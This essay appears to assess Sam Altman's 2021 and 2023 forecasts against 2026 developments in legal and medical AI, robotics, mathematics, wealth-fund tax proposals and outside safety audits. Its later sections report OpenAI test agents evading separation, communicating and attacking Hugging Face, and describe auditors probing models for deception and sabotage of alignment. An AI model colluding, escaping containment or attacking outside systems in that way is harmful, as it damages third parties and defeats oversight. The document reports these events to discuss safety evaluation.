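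Whether that falls short of a professional standard depends partly on how often lawyers would pass, which neither set of results measures. A senior lawyer checking a colleague's draft usually finds something to correct. The mistakes also vary in importance. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for work with an invented claim that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. OpenAI's specialised legal model, Astra for Law, had the top score on that version, passing 20.8% of tasks, and made about three such claims per 100 tasks. Some other leading models made one in most tasks, on average.

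OpenAI did not offer its own product for lawyers until after the deadline. Riley reported the launch on 17 September in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI opened Astra for Law to requests from all ChatGPT Enterprise customers (*Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence*, 2026).

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that do not exist. Charlotin had found 1,352 by April 2026, and Vaquill AI (2026) counted 2,184 in the same database that October. Many of these people were representing themselves and had no lawyer to catch the error. In one Colombian case the user was apparently a judge, and the country's Supreme Court quashed the order. These cases show why the legal profession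 insists on supervision, but the count can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI in the same period. The cases also concern writing more than reading.

Lawyers would have to supervise AI even if it made no mistakes. The D.C. Bar advises its members that they remain responsible for reviewing and verifying the final output, however the work gets done. So the fact that lawyers check the output is poor evidence of what the programs can do, and the test results are better.

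### Medical advice

Medical advice from AI gets less supervision than legal work does, because legal AI tools are typically used by lawyers, who can check the answers, while chatbots typically get medical questions from patients who have no doctor with them. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, and that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Two months before Altman's deadline, programs were therefore giving medical advice on an enormous scale, most of it unsupervised, and the only doubt is about the quality of the advice.

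OpenAI's HealthBench test scores a model's replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. When the company published it in May 2025, its o3 model scored 60% and the older GPT-4o 32%. But a good reply to a well-described case may not help a real patient much. Andrew Bean and colleagues, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the three language models tested identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home.

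The loss happened in the conversation, where people left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Part of a doctor's skill is asking about things the patient hasn't thought to mention, and these models fell well short at that. However, they dated from 2024, and the models available at the deadline were considerably stronger, so we can't tell from the trial how good the advice was by March 2026.

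The rule that a professional must sign off had one narrow exception. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which Doctronic's AI system could renew certain existing prescriptions. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system would act alone. Renewing prescriptions is a small part of medicine and very different from diagnosing a patient.

### The critic who scores the forecast as failed

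Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of AI predictions that its compilers consider wrong, lists Altman's prediction as closed and incorrect. Its stated reasons are that no system reliably reads legal documents and gives medical advice "at professional standard without human oversight", and that people use AI as an assistant. By that standard, the entry is right about law, since a model that completed 7.1% of legal tasks in May 2026 could not practise alone. It is probably right about medicine too, apart from the exception in Utah.

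Altman's sentence contains no such standard. He wrote that programs would "read" and "give advice", and they do both. The entry also puts the predicted arrival in 2025, though five years from March 2021 is March 2026. It already counts the assembly-line and companion forecasts as failures, though they have until 2031 to come true.

Altman's own essay gives grounds for the critic's stricter standard. He argued that the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero once powerful AI "joins the workforce", and he proposed a national fund to share out the resulting wealth. Legal work doesn't become nearly free if a lawyer must still read every page an AI assistant produces. In June 2026 Bloomberg Law described AI's effect on lawyers' efficiency as no bombshell. Altman's forecast came true as he worded it, and early in the case of law, but his economic argument needs a good deal more than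 that.

Karpf guessed in 2022 that in 20 to 30 years many industries would have fitted narrow AI into their existing arrangements, but lawyers did so in about four years. Karpf also expected professions to absorb the tools instead of disappearing. That describes law well, since most lawyers use AI and remain answerable for its output.

Other critics have not discussed the timetable. The computer scientist Cal Newport, quoted in ayjay (2025), compared the essay's opening lines about labour and capital with OpenAI's later interest in advertising and erotic content. That may be a good criticism of the company, but it doesn't show whether programs would read contracts by 2026.

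### Companions before factory workers

Altman was sure that AI would do assembly-line work and less sure that it would provide companions, but so far the forecast about companions has done better. The companion app Replika had been available since 2017, so on a loose reading this forecast, too, described something that already existed. The number of users grew after 2021. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and technology, found in a 2025 survey that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one at least a few times a month. Boys Who Cried AI maintains that no system serves as a "general companion". It is debatable whether a chatbot can be a companion at all, but millions of people use programs that way, several years before the deadline.

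Robots have done factory work since General Motors installed one in 1961, but those machines repeat movements that an engineer has specified. Altman's forecast about factory work is therefore interesting only if it means robots that can see what is in front of them and adjust, as a person does when a part arrives at the wrong angle. A few such robots have reached production lines. Figure, an American humanoid robot company, reported in November 2025 that its machines had spent about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding and contributed to over 30,000 cars. These are the company's own numbers, and 1,250 hours is less than one full-time employee works in a year.

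Under the weaker standard, AI had begun to do assembly-line work by the end of 2025 but had not yet taken over much of it. The forecast has more than four years left. If it is going to come true, a trial at one plant is roughly what one would expect at this stage.

### Discovery before physical work

Science has departed most from the order Altman predicted. He expected AI to make new discoveries in the decades after 2031, when it would also do "almost everything". In September 2026, only six months after his deadline for AI to read legal documents, OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always stay smooth. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to show that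 the fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. A computer has checked the proof.

People may have contributed more to that result than it first appears. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The next month, OpenAI released a proof whose novelty is easier to credit to AI. It proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is intractable. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof's construction is completely new, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). On 4 December, papers from another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central problem in the study of shapes.

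None of this strictly contradicts the essay. Altman wrote that programs would make discoveries in the later decades, not that they would make none before then. But the order of his predictions would have led a reader in 2021 to expect robots on the assembly line well before a machine settled a problem that had defeated mathematicians for generations. By December 2026 AI had settled such a problem, but robots had barely begun assembly-line work.

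This is partly because of how developers train these systems. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can attempt millions of problems and learn from the attempts that work. A robot has to practise in the physical world or in an imperfect simulation, and each physical failure takes time and sometimes damages equipment. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is easier to make machines reason like adults than to give them the perception and movement of a small child, so the reversal should not have been a complete surprise.

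A biologist must run a trial to learn whether a drug works, and a proof-checker can't speed that up. "New scientific discoveries" includes this kind of work as well as mathematics. AI's results in mathematics are therefore strong evidence that Altman was too cautious about discovery that needs only thought, but much weaker evidence about discovery that depends on slow experiments.

Altman later moved discovery ahead of physical work and expected it at least five years sooner than he had in 2021. In his essay "The Gentle Singularity", he expected systems with novel insights in 2026 and robots in 2027, according to *Sam Altman AI Predictions 2026* (Lalwani, 2026). The first of those forecasts has come true.

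### Machines that help to build machines

Altman also expected a "recursive loop of innovation, as these smart machines themselves help us make smarter machines". The mathematician I. J. Good had already written in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Altman's version doesn't require such capable machines, because a machine can help its makers long before it surpasses them. He predicted both that AI would help to develop AI and that this would make progress faster, but he gave no date.

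The first is true. OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for how much AI should help with its research. According to Kuo, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aimed for AI at the level of a "research intern" by September 2026 and AI that can complete research projects independently by 2028. "Intern" is about as hard to score as "read", since interns vary and nobody has agreed on a test. OpenAI later said that AI might do a significant share of its research by March 2028, which is also hard to score.

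Even if we knew AI's exact share of the work, we couldn't tell how much faster the research goes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes half of the work ten times as fast but can't help with the other half. The project now takes 55 days, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 50 days, so research could never go more than twice as fast. The unassisted half might consist of waiting for a large training run to finish, which depends on the supply of chips.

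Outsiders have some evidence for the second claim as well. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was already speeding up research at one leading laboratory, and moved its forecasts earlier largely for that reason. The speed of recent progress is weaker evidence, because AI companies have also spent far more on chips and staff since 2021, which would have sped up progress with or without a loop. No one has yet shown the stronger effect that "recursive" suggests, where each generation of models gives its makers a bigger boost than the last. OpenAI's target for 2028 also goes beyond what Altman described in 2021. In his loop the machines "help us", while a system that completes research projects independently would need much less human involvement.

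## "Moore's Law for Everything": prices, growth and a payment to every adult

Altman expected AI to push the price of many kinds of labour toward zero. Since employers pay for labour at almost every stage of making something, he expected goods to get cheaper too. He gave the example of robots using solar power to build a house on land the buyer already owns, from materials they mine and refine on site. The house would cost little more than renting the robots, and the rent would be low if other robots had made them.

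Altman expected that as labour became cheaper, power would keep shifting "from labor to capital", and that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed. He didn't expect income tax to help much, because AI would leave people with jobs that create little economic value as we now measure it. He therefore proposed taxing companies and land, which he thought would hold most of the wealth, and sharing the proceeds among citizens.

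Altman needed both cheap goods for everyone and valuable companies to tax, but the more of the saving from AI goes to customers, the less is left for shareholders. Suppose a company with sales of $100 million a year spends $60 million on wages and makes a profit of $20 million, and AI then does the employees' work for $5 million. If rivals can do the same, competition pushes prices down and customers get most of the $55 million saving. If they can't, the company keeps the saving and its profit rises to $75 million.

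At the 2022 GovAI seminar, Andrew Trask asked whether a fully automated company facing healthy competition would charge for its products at all. Altman answered that people would still pay for status, exclusivity and beautifully engineered things. That may keep some companies profitable, but if most goods became nearly free, a tax on companies would raise less than he hoped. A tax on land is safer because the supply of land is fixed.

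### The American Equity Fund

Altman called his proposal the American Equity Fund. Every year, companies above a certain valuation would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and private landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment in cash and shares.

To work out the payment, Altman started with $50 trillion of American companies and $30 trillion of privately held land. He assumed that both would double in ten years, to $160 trillion, and that the tax itself would reduce their value by 15%, to $136 trillion. A tax of 2.5% on that sum raises $3.4 trillion, roughly what the federal government collected in all taxes in 2019. Shared among 250 million adults, it comes to $13,600 each, of which about $8,500 would be in shares. (Altman gave the total as about $13,500.)

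Doubling in ten years means growing by about 7.2% a year. Altman said company values had grown at least that fast on average over the past century, and that his figure for land was only "somewhat faster than the historical rate". His calculation therefore assumed almost no extra growth from AI, though he wrote near the end of the essay that once AI starts to arrive, "growth will be extremely rapid". Beside the calculation, he said more cautiously that the payment could be much higher "if AI accelerates growth".

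That "if" is only weak evidence that Altman privately doubted his own forecast, at least for the ten years to 2031. He wanted the support of voters and politicians, and a proposal that works at ordinary growth rates is more likely to convince people who don't believe in the boom. The calculation does show that he did not have, or did not want to defend, a number for how much faster the economy would grow.

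Altman was less careful about prices. He wrote that even without faster growth, $13,500 would buy much more in ten years because technology would have "greatly reduced the cost of goods and services". But if prices fall while incomes hold steady, people can buy more, which economists call real growth. His estimate of what the money would buy therefore included the effect of AI, which he had excluded from his estimate of the fund's size.

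The 15% fall in values also looks too small. A buyer who wants a 4% return will pay $1 million for a plot of land that brings in $40,000 a year. With a yearly tax of 2.5% of the land's value, the plot has to bring in 6.5% of its price to leave the buyer the same return, so the buyer will pay only about $615,000, a fall of 38%. Much the same reasoning applies to shares. If all the values in Altman's calculation fell by 38%, the payment would be about $9,800. A fall of only 15% would make sense if buyers had wanted a return of about 14% before the tax, which is far more than most landlords get. Altman did say that a fall in land prices would be good because it would make land easier to buy and discourage speculation, which is a reasonable defence of the tax but doesn't support the $13,500 estimate.

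### Half as expensive every two years

The essay's title refers to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine everything, including housing, education, food and clothing, becoming "half as expensive every two years" for decades. At that rate, prices would fall by about 29% in one year, 82% in five years and 97% in ten.

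American prices have risen since the essay came out in March 2021. The consumer price index was 264.9 that month, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Inflation Consumer Price Index CPI March 2026* put it at 330.2 five years later, an increase of nearly 25%. Altman had named housing, healthcare and higher education as the costs that had risen most. The Bureau's yearly changes compound to five-year increases of nearly 30% for shelter, about 13% for medical care and roughly 15% for education. Housing that cost $2,000 a month in March 2021 cost nearly $2,600 five years later, whereas it would have cost about $350 if its price had halved every two years. Medical care and education became slightly cheaper relative to everything else, but mainly because other prices rose so fast.

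Altman asked readers to "imagine" the falling prices and said technology "can deliver" them, but he never said when they would start, so none of this refutes him. The comparison shows only that AI had done little to lower the cost of living by the time programs were reading legal documents and giving medical advice.

Altman made a narrower claim at the GovAI seminar, this time as a forecast: "The cost of intelligence will fall by half every two years—or 18 months". He was much too cautious about the price of using AI. In 2021 OpenAI charged $60 for its best GPT-3 model to process a million tokens, the fragments of text a language model works with. In July 2024 it charged 60 cents for a million tokens of output from GPT-4o mini, a far more capable model. That is a hundredfold drop in a little over three years, or a halving about every six months. In a February 2025 blog post, "Three Observations",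 Altman estimated that the cost of a given level of AI was falling about tenfold every year.

A hundredfold drop in the price of AI has had little effect on rents, partly because the kind of intelligence that got cheaper is only one input. If labour makes up 60% of the cost of a product, free labour cuts that cost by 60% once, and labour can then provide no further savings. To keep prices falling, machines would have to make energy, materials and other machines cheaper too, which is what Altman meant by robots that build robots. Robots have barely begun such work. His house example also leaves out land, which can be most of the price of a home in an expensive city. Later in the essay, he predicted that land would rise in value faster than before.

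William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution who spoke at the same seminar, discussed another obstacle, Baumol's cost disease. A haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago. As other workers become more productive and earn more, barbers have to earn more too, or they will take other jobs, so haircuts get more expensive. Gale expected healthcare and education, which involve a lot of human contact, to improve more slowly than computing for similar reasons. An advocate of Altman's view could reply that barbers' pay has to rise only if they have better-paid jobs to leave for, and there may not be many if AI lowers wages everywhere. But people might still insist on a human teacher or nurse, as Altman expected them to in some kinds of work.

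Gale read the halving loosely and thought Altman could claim to be right if productivity in half the economy doubled every four years. That would mean growth of about 19% a year in that half and, at first, around 9% in the economy as a whole. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025*, the American economy grew 2.1% in 2025 after inflation.

### When has GDP grown by 50%?

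Altman suggested that Congress phase the tax in and charge the full 2.5% only once GDP had grown by 50% from the time the law passed. He acknowledged that this sounded slow, because the economy had taken 13 years to grow by 50% to its 2019 level, but he expected AI to make growth much faster.

The "13 years" is right only for nominal GDP, which includes inflation. Nominal GDP rose from about $13.8 trillion in 2006 to about $21.4 trillion in 2019, an increase of 55%. It rose 48% from 2007 to 2019, so 12 years would have been too few. Real GDP, which excludes inflation, grew by only about a quarter between 2006 and 2019, and needed around 20 years to grow by half. Altman didn't say which measure his condition used, but his example suggests nominal GDP.

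If Congress had passed the law when the essay came out, the full tax would start about nine years earlier under nominal GDP than under real GDP. Nominal GDP was then about $22.7 trillion a year, and by the second quarter of 2026 it had reached roughly $32.5 trillion, an increase of 43%. Prices had risen by about 24% and real output by about 15%, so inflation alone had taken the country nearly halfway to the threshold. At a growth rate of 6% a year, nominal GDP would cross it in the first half of 2027. Americans would then start paying the full tax after about six years, as though the AI boom had come, even though much of the growth was just higher prices. At the pace since 2021, real GDP would not reach the threshold until about 2036.

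In an extreme example, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) estimated in August that nominal GDP had grown at an annual rate of 8.0% in the second quarter of 2026, but real GDP at only 1.5%. It later raised its estimate of real growth to 2.2%, and its *GDP Price Index* (2026) page gives real growth of 3.4% for the third quarter. Those rates are healthy, but the United States has had many such quarters without AI, so they aren't the "extremely rapid" growth that Altman expected.

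In the world Altman asked readers to imagine, a condition on nominal GDP would fail in the opposite way, because the country could become several times richer without ever reaching the threshold. If prices fell by 29% a year, real output would have to grow by 41% a year just to keep nominal GDP level. Only a condition on real GDP makes sense if one expects inflation before the boom and falling prices during it.

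### Could such a tax work?

At the GovAI seminar, Gale liked the idea of making everyone an owner and agreed that income tax falls more and more on labour, but he worried about tax avoidance. If the government taxes only companies and land, people can move their money into gold, art and yachts. If it taxes those too, officials have to value things that are rarely sold, every year and for every owner.

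Altman replied that this was why he wanted to tax companies instead of people. A listed company has a public share price and can pay the tax in new shares instead of cash. He didn't mind if the rich bought yachts, because a yacht doesn't grow in value and make its owner ever richer. That answers the worry about fairness better than the worry about revenue. The tax also depends on private companies, whose shares have no public price. For those with revenue above $1 billion, Altman proposed letting the tax build up for a limited number of years until they went public.

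Companies could also move abroad. Altman proposed taxing them according to the share of their revenue that comes from America. When an audience member doubted that this would be simple, Gale said the international problems were solvable, since the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American income. In the essay, Altman was more concerned about companies paying money out to shareholders instead of investing it. Each dollar paid out lowers the company's value and therefore its tax.

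Daniel Susskind argued that social solidarity comes partly from a sense that everyone is contributing through their work and taxes, which a payment to all adults does nothing to provide. Better tax design would not solve this problem. Altman strongly agreed and said a basic income was only half the solution. He hoped people would find meaning in making art and games and in helping to decide which values AI should have. Gale suggested adding a wage subsidy, which tops up people's earnings and so gives them a reason to work. He also said studies of basic incomes had found at most a small drop in how much people work.

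Ben Garfinkel asked why the government should hand out shares instead of cash. Gale thought it would make little difference in the short run, but that people might be more likely to keep shares and build up savings over ten or twenty years. Altman thought the difference was mostly psychological, because someone who gets $3,000 in cash and then sees Amazon's shares go up resents Jeff Bezos for getting richer, while someone who gets an Amazon share is pleased.

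The fund would also pay only Americans, even if AI lowered wages in countries that had no AI companies to tax. When asked about this, Altman said the world would eventually need a global solution, but did not offer one.

### From "American Equity" to a public wealth fund

Altman had proposed such payments before OpenAI had a large language model. On 27 November 2017, according to Quartz, he published a blog post, *American Equity*, proposing that every adult citizen receive a yearly share of GDP. Altman, who was then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, warned that automation would by default concentrate wealth, and therefore power, "in a tiny number of hands". He suggested starting with a few hundred dollars each and building up to 10–20% of GDP once GDP per person had doubled.

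Altman feared concentrated wealth and proposed paying people as owners before he made forecasts about AI with specific dates. In 2021 he lowered the threshold and proposed a way to fund the scheme, having barely discussed funding in 2017. The size of the scheme hardly changed. If GDP had grown by half from its level in early 2021, the $3.4 trillion in his later calculation would have been about 10% of it, the bottom of the 2017 range.

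OpenAI's 2023 plan for AGI mentioned a basic income only in connection with an experiment the company might sponsor. But on 6 April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper with a proposal much closer to Altman's. Altman called it a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), and OpenAI describes its ideas on the paper's web page as "intentionally early and exploratory". The company had received more than 400 responses by June, and in August it announced grants to 14 independent projects.

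One of OpenAI's ideas is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake, "including those not invested in financial markets" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). OpenAI also wanted to move taxes from payrolls toward corporate income and capital gains. It feared that the payroll taxes behind programmes such as Social Security could collapse as AI took over more work, Fortune (2026) explained. Altman's 2021 essay used the same reasoning but rejected a tax on company profits, preferring a tax paid in shares because companies can disguise, defer or move their profits. OpenAI also raised the possibility of taxing automated labour. Gale had called that idea "really bad" when Bill Gates proposed it, since nobody can say what counts as a robot, and by Gale's reckoning even a washing machine might.

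On 18 June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a stake in the largest AI companies. They would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock into a national fund, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reported that the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, which would also have to give up half of any shares they issued later. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block company decisions. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or a little over $1,000 for every American, including children.

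Sanders cited OpenAI's own proposal as a precedent, according to Thomson Reuters. Altman had asked to meet him earlier that month. Munis (2026) reported in *Make AI work for ordinary people* that Altman agreed the public should have equity in AI companies but said he could not support a 50% stake. She thought the bill unlikely to pass, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable, so it was unclear where a 5% dividend would come from. The lack of profits would have been less of a problem for Altman's 2021 fund, because citizens would have received shares they could sell.

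Altman's 2021 tax would have taken 2.5% of every large company each year. An investor who bought no more shares would lose about half of their stake to it in 27 years. Sanders would take half of each company in one day, but only from AI companies.

By the summer of 2026 Altman was suggesting much less. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cited a Financial Times report that he had raised the idea of each leading AI company giving 5% of its equity to a US fund. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that OpenAI's own offer was 1–5% and that the company had been discussing a fund with White House officials for more than a year. If all the companies in Sanders's estimate gave 5%, the fund would hold about $700 billion. At the same 5% dividend, it would pay each of Altman's 250 million adults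 about $140 a year, roughly a hundredth of what he had promised in 2021.

In the op-ed *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, the investor Scott Stanford complained that the plans of 2026 all leave the equity with the government and that none explain how citizens would receive any money. The second complaint is unfair to Sanders, whose bill includes a yearly payment, but it is a good objection to a donated stake with no rules for paying people. President Trump also wanted the public to own part of the AI companies, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for it.

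When Altman proposed his tax in 2021, it would have cost OpenAI very little, because the company's revenue was far below the $1 billion at which he wanted private companies to start owing it. At a valuation of $850 billion, OpenAI would owe about $21 billion a year. Giving up 5% of the company once would cost it about $42 billion, equal to two years of the tax, which Altman wanted every large company to pay indefinitely.

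## "Planning for AGI and beyond" (February 2023)

Altman's 2021 essay was about how AI would affect work and wealth. Two years later, his "Planning for AGI and beyond" explained how OpenAI hoped to reach AGI without causing a catastrophe. OpenAI thought the benefits were so large that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. It also expected "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption", and said it would act as if the risks were existential, meaning they could threaten humanity's survival.

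OpenAI's main answer to these risks was iterative deployment, which meant releasing successively stronger systems so that the company and society could learn from each before the next. OpenAI argued that if AI arrived gradually, people would have time to see what was happening, adapt the economy and pass regulations "while the stakes are relatively low". The company put little faith in planning "in a vacuum", because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong and sound theories often worked out strangely in practice.

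Wide use can reveal faults that testing misses. Suppose a chatbot has a fault that shows up in one conversation in a million. A team that tries 10,000 conversations before release has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Once people are having 100 million conversations a day, it shows up about 100 times daily. If the fault is a rude answer, it does little harm and the developers can fix it, but if the system helps someone make a weapon, it could do serious harm before the developers learn of the fault.

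OpenAI therefore thought it had to become more cautious as AGI came nearer. It said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing systems shifted. The possible harms included "accelerating an unsafe race". But OpenAI didn't specify what would count as a shift. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had told Altman in comments on a draft that this passage was too vague to understand. Altman's only change was to add "around continuous deployment", which narrowed the promise but didn't make it easier to check.

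OpenAI applied similar reasoning to takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It considered a slower takeoff "easier to make safe", because it would give researchers more time to solve safety problems by experiment and society more time to adapt. But it thought AGI might be able to speed up its own development, and it expected even a takeoff that started slowly to "happen pretty quickly in the final stages".

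If developers take 24 months to build AGI's first successor, and each new system halves the time needed to build the next, the following four successors take 12 months, six months, three months and six weeks. People have two years to learn from the original AGI before something better replaces it, but only six weeks to learn from its fourth successor. Releasing systems one by one therefore gives people the least time to learn when the systems are most dangerous. To address this, OpenAI proposed that developers coordinate and slow down "at critical junctures". Slowing the field, unlike releasing its own systems gradually, required its rivals' cooperation.

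### No date for AGI

OpenAI gave no date for any of this, although in 2021 Altman had put dates on his own forecasts. It acknowledged that progress "could hit a wall", and wrote in a footnote that AGI "could happen soon or far in the future".

Soares published his comments alongside parts of the draft, so we can see which hedges and forecasts predated his objections. The draft already included the wall, as well as the sentence about the final stages, which Soares agreed with and Altman published unchanged. Neither was a concession to Soares, at least, and both probably reflect Altman's own views.

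The post still provides some evidence about timing. OpenAI wrote that its systems were getting closer to AGI and that there were things to do "now" to prepare for it, which suggests it didn't expect to wait until the 2080s. But the post is also consistent with a belief that AGI had a 20% chance of arriving within ten years.

### When Altman wrote it

OpenAI's leaders already had GPT-4 when they published the post. The company had finished training it in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, an account of the model's risks. That was three months before ChatGPT's release and six months before the post. So although the post appeared 12 weeks after ChatGPT, it may not have been only a response to ChatGPT's success.

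OpenAI also started recruiting outside experts that August to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4, and more than 50 eventually took part. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not. Altman wrote in February that outsiders should check new systems before release, which OpenAI was already doing in part.

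The wording is more recent than that. Soares did not date the draft he saw, but in it Altman cited ChatGPT as an example of a more steerable model, so he probably wrote or revised it after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November. Altman also thanked ten named people for reviewing drafts, including two Microsoft executives, two OpenAI board members and Paul Christiano, who ran ARC. Collecting comments from so many busy people usually takes weeks, which suggests that he had a draft by early February at the latest.

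In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offered a different explanation, which he called total guesswork. In February Microsoft had launched a Bing chatbot built on an early version of GPT-4, and it had threatened users. Alexander suspected that the bad publicity had made OpenAI more receptive to safety researchers who were proposing tests like ARC's. But the worst stories about Bing came out only about ten days before OpenAI's post, so they more likely sped up the post than prompted it.

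Altman probably addressed the general public because of ChatGPT's success. That success explains less of what he wrote about stronger systems, because OpenAI had already been testing one for six months.

### Independent audits

Altman listed several safeguards that he thought AI companies should adopt, starting with having "efforts like ours submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". OpenAI called this important but promised only to discuss audits in more detail later in 2023, which it did. In July it joined six other companies in a voluntary commitment to the White House that included outside testing before release. In December it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to develop and release, which also provided for outside audits.

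Even so, the tests of GPT-4 were not an audit in the usual sense. A financial auditor checks a company's claims against an agreed standard and can publish an unfavourable opinion. OpenAI chose GPT-4's testers itself and admitted that its choices probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. The testers also used earlier versions of the model than the one OpenAI released.

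OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described independent assessments as critical, but the company kept a good deal of control over them. When METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could read the model's unedited reasoning, which outsiders don't normally see. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

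The following month, it became clear that audits before release would not be enough. Not For Private Gain (2026) reconstructed how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had not released the models involved, so a check just before release would have come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) made this argument in September, calling for outsiders to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. In 2023, OpenAI had said of such earlier checks only that independent review before training "may be important" at some point.

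On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI explained what it wanted them to examine, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The company would write "safety cases", structured arguments that it was managing the risks of an activity adequately, and would state the assumptions and remaining risks in each. Assessors would check whether the evidence supported each argument and whether staff had kept to its conditions. They would also look for training methods that reward deception.

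On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations that would do such work.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, some of them published |
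| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

Apollo Research gave the size and length of its project in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. It may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its report. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit's board. The Hugging Face attack involved unreleased models, so the public could still learn very little if Transluce found signs of something similar.

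Other researchers complained about the limits. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that Altman had not kept his September pledge. That seems right, but OpenAI was letting outsiders examine its training, which the 2023 post had suggested only for later.

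OpenAI and five other companies have since promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the companies have finished writing the standards. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

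### Limits on training, and what governments can see

OpenAI was more tentative about compute. It wrote that at some point it "may be important" for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows. Suppose the compute used for the largest training run quadruples every year, growing about a thousandfold in five years. If developers agreed to only double it each year, the same growth would take ten years, which would give everyone five more years to prepare without anyone having to stop.

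The leading developers have made no such agreement. OpenAI hedged the idea too heavily for this to count as a broken promise. The limits it proposed in November 2026 concern what systems can do rather than how much compute goes into them.

It was firmer about the need for public standards on when to stop a training run, refuse to release a model or withdraw one from use. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework covers part of this. The company is supposed to stop developing a model once it reaches a "critical" level of ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research. But that rule did not prevent the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to one of their tests on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its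 hacking tests three days later.

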